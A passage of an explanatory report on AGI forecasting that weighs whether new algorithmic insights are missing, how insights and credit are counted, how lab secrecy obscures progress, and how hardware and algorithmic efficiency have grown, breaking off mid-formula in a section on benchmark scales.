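Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. His new company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. Much of what he finds missing is the ability to keep learning from experience. His proposed design, OaK, would set its own sub-problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and plan with those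 skills instead of single movements. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton considers the design complete in theory but cannot build it yet, and thinks AGI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. His account implies that some of what is missing is integration or implementation.

The critics agree that language models are not enough but disagree about what should replace them. Sutton dismisses world models that only simulate low-level physics, and says a model should be able to predict whether taking a particular job would make someone happy. Byrnes thinks that after the first impressive results, at most about 30 person-years of work would lead to superintelligence, whereas LeCun says a small team working in secret cannot possibly solve the problem. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for any particular missing algorithm than it first appears. LeCun and Sutton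 also each run a company that sells investors an alternative to language models, so they have a financial interest in their view, as the leading laboratories do in the opposite one.

### Two breakthroughs made from existing parts

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Their neural network, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks then became the dominant approach in computer vision.

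The main algorithms behind deep learning were decades old before hardware made them practical. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce a network's error, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern in every part of an image, date from 1982, and LeCun trained them with backpropagation in 1989. But deep networks were impractical to train on ordinary processors, which handled instructions largely one after another and had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, designed for video games, perform many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker reports that a 2012 system needed 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, while a system built a year later did the same task with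 two cores and four graphics chips.

The remaining component was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images that became available around 2010. Combining the parts still took skill. The network was too big for one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky split it across two and trained it for five or six days. The team also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples.

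AlexNet is a good example of integration, but it is weak evidence that integration causes long delays. It came only about two years after the release of ImageNet. For most of the 23 years after LeCun's 1989 network, the field lacked the necessary hardware and data. Someone who said in 1995 that known algorithms mainly needed more of both would have been right.

Reasoning models have a similar history. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models solved more mathematics problems if the prompt contained examples with the intermediate steps written out. Reinforcement learning was much older, and Google had used it to train programs that beat the best human players at Go. OpenAI combined the two in o1, a model released in September 2024 that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

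The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and each attempt then receives a score:

**score = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem**

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, gives each right attempt a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (DeepSeek also scales the scores by how much the rewards vary.) Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns ways of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers.

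If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16, compared with 81% for a model that solves it once in ten. The method therefore needed a base model that was already fairly good, which took a lot of pretraining. As with AlexNet, researchers could not have combined the parts successfully much earlier.

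It also wasn't obvious which parts to combine. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and using the kind of tree search that Go programs use, and reported that neither worked well. The discovery that a simple check of the final answer was enough could itself be called an insight, so the line between insight and integration is not sharp.

### Ideas that suit the hardware

AlexNet also shows that the hardware of the day can make a good idea look bad. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. While neural networks ran poorly on ordinary processors, most AI researchers built systems out of logical rules, which ran well on those machines and were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the field's most popular programming languages.

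The advantage has since moved to neural networks, because chipmakers now design AI chips around the matrix multiplications these networks use. Hooker's example of a design this puts at a disadvantage is the capsule network, an image recognition system meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could crowd out rivals such as text diffusion in the same way. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, by Hooker's figures, so few companies would build one to test an unproven idea.

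If Hooker is right, the missing algorithm could already be in a published paper whose results looked poor. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that the usual separation of memory and processor wastes energy on moving data back and forth. lsusr considered whether the right algorithm might run badly on ordinary computers but thought this unlikely to be what holds AI back, since a universal computer can run any algorithm. That is true, but an algorithm that runs a thousand times too slowly will rarely get a fair test. However, people could use the hardware lottery to excuse almost any failed idea, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

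### Did the breakthroughs wait for data?

Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016), in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, suggested that data had been the real constraint. For each of six well-known breakthroughs, he counted how many years earlier the key algorithm had been published and the key dataset had become available.

| Breakthrough | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
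| Deep Blue's win over Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image classification | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on six famous successes, a small and selective sample that leaves out datasets that led nowhere. The comparison also omits hardware, which improved enormously during those 18 years. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search on special hardware, whereas Wissner-Gross emphasises its library of 700,000 grandmaster games.

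The way he dated the components also favours his conclusion. He dated each algorithm from its first version, although the winning systems used later variants, but he dated Watson's documents from their latest update. The choice of date matters a lot for GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, three years after the transformer. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that began in 2008, but the pages used were from 2016 to 2019. The delay from the dataset was therefore twelve years if counted from the start of the archive, or one year if counted from the latest pages.

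Wissner-Gross also predicted that, with the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams and write long creative works within a few years. Machines now do both, but their developers used far more computing and the transformer, which did not exist in 2016. Data may still have mattered as much as he thought. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* credits each of four big advances in language models to a new source of data. The problems with checkable answers that reasoning models learn from are also a new source of data, although they were useful only with a method for learning from them.

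### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

People who think no new insight is needed often cite Sutton himself, whose *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes the program. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding. Search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go 20 years later, and statistical methods won in speech recognition. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because a project lasts only a few years, so they treat computing power as fixed even though it keeps getting cheaper.

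But search and learning are themselves ideas, and in each of Sutton's examples someone had to find a way to use the extra computation. His essay is more about what kind of idea to look for, namely a general way of learning instead of rules about grammar or the shapes of objects. Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be such a way of learning.

The scaling hypothesis is that known kinds of neural network will acquire general abilities without another fundamental insight if developers keep increasing their size, data and computing. Sutton does not believe this. He told 金 that he was disappointed by the past eight years, because programs such as AlphaZero had shown that a system could learn from its own simulated experience, but the industry had then come to depend on data produced by people.

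Progress since 2020 has nevertheless favoured advocates of scaling over sceptics. Hooker saw signs of diminishing returns from larger models that year. Between two versions of the image classifier Inception, parameters rose from 21.8 million to 41.1 million, but accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models went on improving for years afterwards, so a plateau in one family of networks was a poor guide to the rest. But as well as making models bigger, developers added methods such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, so their success supports combining scaling with other methods more than it supports scaling alone.

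### Which objections survive in late 2026?

The sceptics' predictions were worst on language and mathematics. lsusr expected language comprehension to be easy once someone had built an artificial mouse brain, but language models arrived first, and nobody has built the mouse brain. LeCun has long argued that producing text one word at a time is a poor way to reason, and that systems should search in an abstract space instead. Yet Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that a language model can contribute to original research in mathematics. LeCun accepts that language models do well at mathematics and programming, and attributes this to the predictable sequences in those fields, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But the proof was not predictable, since mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859. It seems more likely that models do well in these fields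 because a program can check their answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy.

LeCun's objection about the physical world has held up better. He points out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can. The comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning how objects move, but AI systems also start with a great deal of training and still adapt less well to unfamiliar physical situations. This doesn't show that they need a world model of LeCun's kind. In November 2026 he repeated that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Leading developers already train on images as well as text, so his claim could be true of text-only training without applying to their systems.

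Language models also haven't passed Byrnes's test. He said they would never found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Even in the Riemann proof, a person chose the problem and guided the search, which fits his view that people still have to keep large projects on track. But models could come very close to general intelligence before passing such a demanding test, and he gives no easier milestone that would show sooner whether he is wrong.

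The objection about continual learning may be the most important one left. Hooker noted in 2020 that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Today's language models can keep notes and use them later, but ordinary use does not change their parameters, so they do not build up skill in a job as a new employee does. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by resetting a few of its least useful units at a time. If he is right, solving this problem requires making a published method work in a very large model, not discovering a new algorithm.

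## How is a missing or past insight identified, and who gets the credit?

Whether Sutton is right about continual learning depends partly on what counts as a new idea, and forecasters who think a lack of ideas is what holds back AGI need some way to count them. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to do this by listing the major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each. It also published an interactive model that used the list to estimate a date for AGI.

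### Counting insights

*More Insight Timelines* points out that the list reaches back to China's Han Dynasty, whose mathematicians could solve systems of linear equations. In a revised version of the model, the group defined insights as fundamental advances in understanding that raise a system's capacity without using more resources. This definition separates ideas from computing power, which the group thought would not be enough by itself. A forecaster who accepts the scaling hypothesis would reject the model on this point, since the hypothesis implies that few or no insights are missing.

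According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the model alongside Cotra's, the group counted only discoveries at least as significant as LSTM (long short-term memory). This is a 1997 network design by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that carries information across long sequences such as sentences. The group fitted a straight line to the number of such discoveries since 1945 and assumed that researchers would go on making them at the same rate. The user has to guess what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. The date then follows from a short calculation:

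**years left = insights found × (1 − share found) ÷ (share found × insights per year)**

Suppose researchers found 80 insights between 1946 and 2026, one a year. If a user thinks these are 80% of what AGI needs, that implies a total of 100. Twenty would be missing, and at the same rate researchers would find the last in 2046. Other guesses at the percentage give very different dates.

| Share already found | Total needed | Still missing | Date of the last insight |
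|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84 | 4 | 2030 |
| 90% | 89 | 9 | 2035 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 2046 |
| 50% | 160 | 80 | 2106 |
| 20% | 400 | 320 | 2346 |

The list has little effect on the dates. A list of 800 insights, found at ten a year, would give the same dates, because the formula uses only the number of insights found divided by the number found per year. At a constant rate, that ratio is the 80 years the search has lasted. Almost everything else in the answer comes from the user's guess.

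Users who don't want to commit to one share can enter a probability distribution, or let the model use a Pareto distribution, which takes seriously the possibility that most of the insights are still missing. If researchers have been finding insights steadily for T years, the chance that the last one is still missing after t more years is then:

**(T ÷ (T + t))ᵏ**

A larger exponent k means more confidence that AGI is near. Epoch AI summarised the model's output as an 8% chance of AGI by 2050, 15% by 2100 and a median later than the year 3000. Setting T to 77 years (1945 to 2022) and k to 0.25 comes close to those figures. With k at 1, the chance by 2050 rises to 27% and the median moves to 2099. Nobody can work out the right exponent from a list of past insights.

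The straight line is doubtful too. Epoch AI notes that the model would be too optimistic if researchers have found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When Epoch AI's staff combined five forecasting models, they gave this one 3% of the weight and Cotra's 50%.

Counting insights also ignores how important each one is. *More Insight Timelines* proposes a similar list for AI safety research, with judgments of relative importance. Without such judgments, the transformer counts the same as any other discovery that meets the LSTM threshold. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* distinguishes problems solved in a moment of realisation from those solved by persistent work, and raises the possibility that people looking back after AGI arrives won't be able to find any key insights.

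### Many small pieces or a few large ones

Hanson thinks most innovation is incremental. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that on a chart of the best locomotive of each period since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Large ideas usually need many small matching ideas before they work, which makes progress steadier.

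AGI would probably arrive with less warning if it depended on one large insight than if it depended on many small ones. Suppose the expected wait is 50 years. If AGI needs a single insight that could come at any time, there is a 2% chance of it in the next year and a 10% chance within about five years. If it needs 100 insights that arrive at an average of two a year, the expected wait is the same, but the chance of AGI within 44 years is only about 10%. Hanson used this kind of reasoning to argue that an early surprise was unlikely.

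Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, offered DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a few large insights. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Earlier versions of the program used two neural networks and learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network and learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players within three days without needing the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries.

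Hanson replied that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are, though two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He suggested looking at citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives a distribution with nearly the same shape in most disciplines. Hanson expected a field with unusually lumpy progress to have unusually concentrated citations, and he doubted that machine learning did. But he later conceded that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field, not on its size. In that case, the distributions would look alike however lumpy progress was, and comparing them would not test his view.

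Measuring one of the lumps is more direct. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer at between 3× and 46×. It also estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance every eight to nine months, a gain of about 18,000× over ten years. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer then accounts for 11% of a decade's progress if its gain was 3×, and 39% if it was 46×. The lower share fits Hanson's view well, but the higher one would be a lot for a single design.

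In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The speed of progress since then is strong evidence against that forecast, but much weaker evidence against his claim that innovation comes mostly in small pieces, since small improvements can also arrive quickly.

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb would have added nothing to its yield on their own, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Anyone who looked only at the yield would have credited all of it to the last improvement.

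### Dividing credit between ideas

Researchers usually find out what one component contributes with an ablation. They remove the component, retrain the system and measure how much performance falls. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did this with AlexNet and found that removing any of its middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Ablations are harder to interpret when ideas affect one another. Suppose idea A alone doubles algorithmic efficiency and idea B alone multiplies it by 1.5, but the two together multiply it by six. The credit each idea gets then depends on how it is measured. Adding A to the original system doubles efficiency, but removing A from the system with both ideas cuts efficiency to a quarter.

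| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each idea alone to the old system | 2× | 1.5× | 3× |
| Remove each idea alone from the new system | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| Add A, then B | 2× | 3× | 6× |
| Add B, then A | 4× | 1.5× | 6× |
| Average over both orders | 2.8× | 2.1× | 6× |

Adding each idea separately to the old system misses half the real gain, while removing each one separately from the new system counts part of the gain twice. Adding the ideas in sequence gives the right total, but whichever idea comes second gets all the credit for the benefit of combining them.

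In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members do better together. Each member's share, now called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining. Gains in efficiency multiply, so the average used here is the geometric mean. A is worth 2× if it comes first and 4× if it comes second, so its share is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8×. B's share is √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.1×, and the two shares multiply to 6×. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applies Shapley values to image recognition and attributes between 30% and 55% of the improvement to computing and the rest to data and algorithms.

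Testing every combination of ideas soon becomes expensive, because ten ideas make 1,024 combinations and each needs its own training run. Researchers therefore often test ideas one at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) multiplies the gains from such tests and compares the result with the combined gain in language models.

Forecasters sometimes need to know how much an insight would add to what already exists, rather than its fair share of the credit. If B already exists and A is missing, finding A will multiply efficiency by 4, not by its average of 2.8. A researcher who tried A before anyone knew of B would have measured only a 2× gain and might have dropped it.

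DeepMind's own tests bear on Yudkowsky's example. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with versions that lacked its main changes. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 Elo points, a lead at which a player can expect to win about 97% of games. Residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers of the network, added more than 600. The advance therefore had at least two large parts, and DeepMind had borrowed one of them, residual connections, from image recognition.

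### Dividing credit between people

Credit for residual connections is hard to assign. In May 2015, Schmidhuber and two colleagues in Switzerland published Highway Networks, in which learned gates control how much of the signal skips a layer. That December, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, in which the skip is always open. They called Highway Networks concurrent work and pointed out that it had not shown gains beyond 100 layers. Schmidhuber regards residual networks as a special case of his group's design.

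Such coincidences are common. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They thought an invention becomes likely once a culture has the parts the invention needs. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. He suggested that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up when they saw that someone had published first. Merton counted at least 32 multiple discoveries involving Lord Kelvin. In his view, a great scientist makes many discoveries that a number of lesser ones would otherwise have made between them, so physics without Kelvin would have advanced more slowly in many areas but would still have advanced in all of them.

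Chance can produce the same pattern, as Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples are grabbed by two people and 61 by three, close to the 179 pairs and 51 triples in Merton's collection. But 368 apples go untouched. So even with a long record of simultaneous discovery, many findable ideas may have gone unfound.

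More researchers would change that quickly. With 5,000 people reaching, only about seven apples would remain. Since AI research has grown enormously, a long delay over an idea already within reach has become less likely. The record of multiples includes only insights that people have already found, so it can't show that a long delay is unlikely for ideas that are out of reach, such as those nobody has enough computing to test.

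Schmidhuber has spent years arguing that his field credits the wrong people. When LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton reviewed deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, he objected that they had left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in the Soviet Union from 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the modern form of backpropagation in 1970. Hinton replied to a later complaint in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said his contribution was to show clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular.

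Another dispute concerns generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces fake data, such as images, and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. Schmidhuber considers the method a special case of a scheme he published in 1990, and closely related to predictability minimisation, another scheme he published in the early 1990s. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that their networks are trained entirely through competition with each other, whereas in predictability minimisation the competition only supplements another training goal.

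These arguments are hard to settle because the two sides credit different achievements. Schmidhuber credits the first publication of an idea, while Hinton credits the demonstration that persuaded others to use it. In a list like the Median Group's, this choice can move backpropagation from 1986, when Hinton and his co-authors made it popular, to 1970 or earlier. It also affects the explanation of what held AI back. If Linnainmaa had the method in 1970, a missing insight cannot explain why researchers made so little use of it in neural networks for the next 16 years. The more often Schmidhuber is right about priority, the longer good ideas went unused, and the stronger the case that hardware, data or neglect was the constraint.

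How much a discoverer changes the date of AGI depends on how much longer someone else would have taken to find the same insight. OpenAI did not publish the method behind its reasoning model o1, but four months after the release, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described similar methods within days of each other. Both companies knew from o1 that the general approach worked, so four months understates how long they would have needed on their own. Still, the case suggests that progress can depend on an insight without depending on any particular discoverer.

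### Secrecy and AI discoverers

Merton thought scientists fight over priority because recognition is their reward for making a discovery public. A company that sells AI models may prefer to keep its discoveries secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that AI is speeding up the company's research. Readers cannot see most of the evidence for that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

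In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) laments that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the missing parts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That analysis might have helped to show whether ideas or computing now limit progress. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but outsiders can't check whether this is true.

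Secrecy also hides insights that people had without help from AI. Anthropic interviewed its staff about the jump in ability in its model Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Outsiders don't know what those advances are, so they can't add them to a list of insights.

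Hidden discoveries could greatly change the result of the Median Group's calculation. In the example with 20 insights missing, if companies have secretly found ten of them and are finding the others at three a year, the wait is a little over three years instead of 20. But an analyst who knew how many secrets each company had still couldn't get the total by adding those numbers, because if Merton is right, several companies will often have found the same thing, and secrecy prevents anyone from noticing the duplicates. Secrecy also slows the field, because each company has to repeat work that its rivals have already done.

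The public record may already be misleading for this reason. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven public series on the efficiency of algorithms, including contests to train small neural networks as fast as possible, and found no clear acceleration by August 2026. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding efficiencies at an increasing rate and keeping them private. Companies do announce some efficiencies. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had made one operation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. That saving is far below the LSTM bar, and it would take 69 like it to halve the training time. But if Hanson is right, much of progress consists of such small savings, which a list of major insights leaves out.

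There is no settled way to credit discoveries made by AI systems. In its survey of mathematics, METR names "Alpöge and Claude Fable" for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro for a problem in number theory, but it names only OpenAI's Astra for constructing a long-sought kind of infinite group. In security research, 15 flaws in the data-transfer program cURL carry an AI credit, and for 14 of them the credit gives the discoverer's employer, an AI security company, and not the method. Only 1.3% of the flaws that Microsoft disclosed in roughly the first seven months of 2026 carry any sign of AI involvement, although the company has said that AI is helping defenders find more flaws.

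In contests between algorithms, the number of contributions credited to AI is also a poor measure of how much AI contributes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, whose entrants compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, METR counted five contributions credited to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. Entrants began setting records more regularly in September 2025, and METR thinks it conceivable that they were using AI without mentioning it.

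The human part in a discovery can be just as hard to credit. METR's survey, which still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open in August 2026, quotes Anthropic's account of a result on it. In that account, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that such a simple request can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. An ablation would not settle how to divide the credit. If neither Claude nor the people who built it and set it to work could have reached the result alone, removing either removes the whole result, and the Shapley value gives each side half the credit. The human half would be shared by Sumner, Anthropic's engineers and all the mathematicians whose work Claude had learned from.

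## How fast have hardware and algorithms each improved?

Researchers can measure how much computing all algorithmic improvements have saved together by comparing how much it took to train older and newer models that perform equally well. They don't need to decide who deserves credit for any of the improvements. The results are far less certain than measurements of hardware, because anyone can look up a chip's price and speed, but there are no such figures for algorithms.

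### The price of computing

AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. The data cover 24 types of chip. Chips can do more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers, so Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handled.

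The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then began to double roughly every year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The trend also depends on which chips people buy. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but spending on the GB300 was about 20 times higher. Part of the gap in performance per dollar arises because Google did not sell the TPU v6e, so Epoch AI used what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

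Earlier growth was similar or slightly slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the price-performance of graphics chips used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40% a year. That is within the newer estimate's confidence interval, so there is no clear sign that chips are getting cheaper faster than before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the rate over six decades at about 1.5× a year.

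### Cheaper chips or larger budgets?

The training compute of leading models has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.2× a year for models released after 2018. It attributes this to chip speed, which grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips in a training run, which grew 1.69×, and the length of the run, which grew 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth.

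The price of computing has fallen more slowly than chip performance has risen, because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth rates of 1.5× a year for performance per dollar and 3.5× for spending. At those rates, cheaper computing accounts for 24% of the growth in training compute and larger budgets for 76%. *From AGI to ASI* uses a lower figure of 2.5× a year for investment in hardware over the past decade, which raises the share from cheaper computing to 31%.

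Larger budgets have therefore supplied roughly 70 to 75% of the growth. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year until 2030, the largest models will use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Price-performance growth of 1.5× a year would supply a factor of 7.6 over those five years, so spending on a single training run would have to rise about 400-fold to supply the rest.

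### Early measurements of algorithms

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was one of the first broad comparisons of progress in algorithms and hardware. Grace collected performance records for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. The data were noisy, but in most of these fields the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

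*Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a later experiment that tested this more directly on logic problems. Researchers ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

The first careful measurement for neural networks was OpenAI's 2020 study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had in 2012, a gain of about 1.7× a year. The 44-fold result is stronger evidence than a comparison of published results because they trained the networks themselves, but it covers only one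 task at one level of accuracy. On English-to-French translation, the study found a 61-fold gain in three years, or almost 4× a year.

### The threefold yearly gain in language models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and eight co-authors used existing language models because retraining hundreds of them would have cost too much. They found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and how well each predicted standard samples of Wikipedia or newspaper text.

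They began with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) falls as the model gets bigger and trains on more data. They then changed the formula so that each parameter and each piece of data counts for more as time passes:

**L = E + A ÷ (N × gᵗ)ᵅ + B ÷ (D × hᵗ)ᵝ**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data and t the number of years since a starting date. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The added factors g and h measure how much more effective parameters and data become each year. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g × h a year. For example, if parameters become 1.2 times as effective and data 2.5 times as effective, the same compute becomes three times as effective.

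*Algorithmic progress in language models* tests about 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit. In the published text, the preferred version implies that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 6.1 months. The median across versions is 7.5 months, the source of the widely quoted figure of 3× a year. The abstract gives a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to 64× to 1.5× a year.

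The study also divided progress between algorithms and computing. From 2014 to 2023, improvement at the estimated rate would have raised algorithmic efficiency about 22,000-fold, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing then accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. When the study used Shapley values to divide the credit for better predictions, computing received 60 to 95%. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, 81% of the improvement came from more parameters and data and 19% from using them more efficiently. Developers were rapidly increasing the size of their models in this period, so these shares would be different if computing had grown more slowly.

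### A problem with dividing by the effect of scale

The formula converts a year's progress into an equivalent amount of computing by comparing it with the benefit of a bigger training run. The study estimated β at about 0.04, so doubling the data lowers the data-related part of the loss by about 2.7%. If that part is 2.7% lower a year later for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the year's progress was worth a doubling of the data.

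Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that β is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms. With that value, doubling the data lowers the same part of the loss by 23%, and a 2.7% improvement has the same effect as only 8% more data. As a first estimate, he suggests that the study overstated the growth rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

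Whitfill argues that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms might not use a huge dataset, because it can already beat its rivals. The formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, so in this case it would underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the gains that come with time. It could instead underestimate those gains if companies with the best algorithms also collect the most data. In his simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

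Ho and his co-authors attribute the low value of β to the small size of many models in their data. Whitfill says that the factor of nine is very rough and that other differences between the studies could explain it. His criticism makes the estimate of 3× a year less certain but doesn't establish a lower one.

### Putting every model on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover more abilities, but the best models soon score close to 100% on each one, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They can compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

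The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

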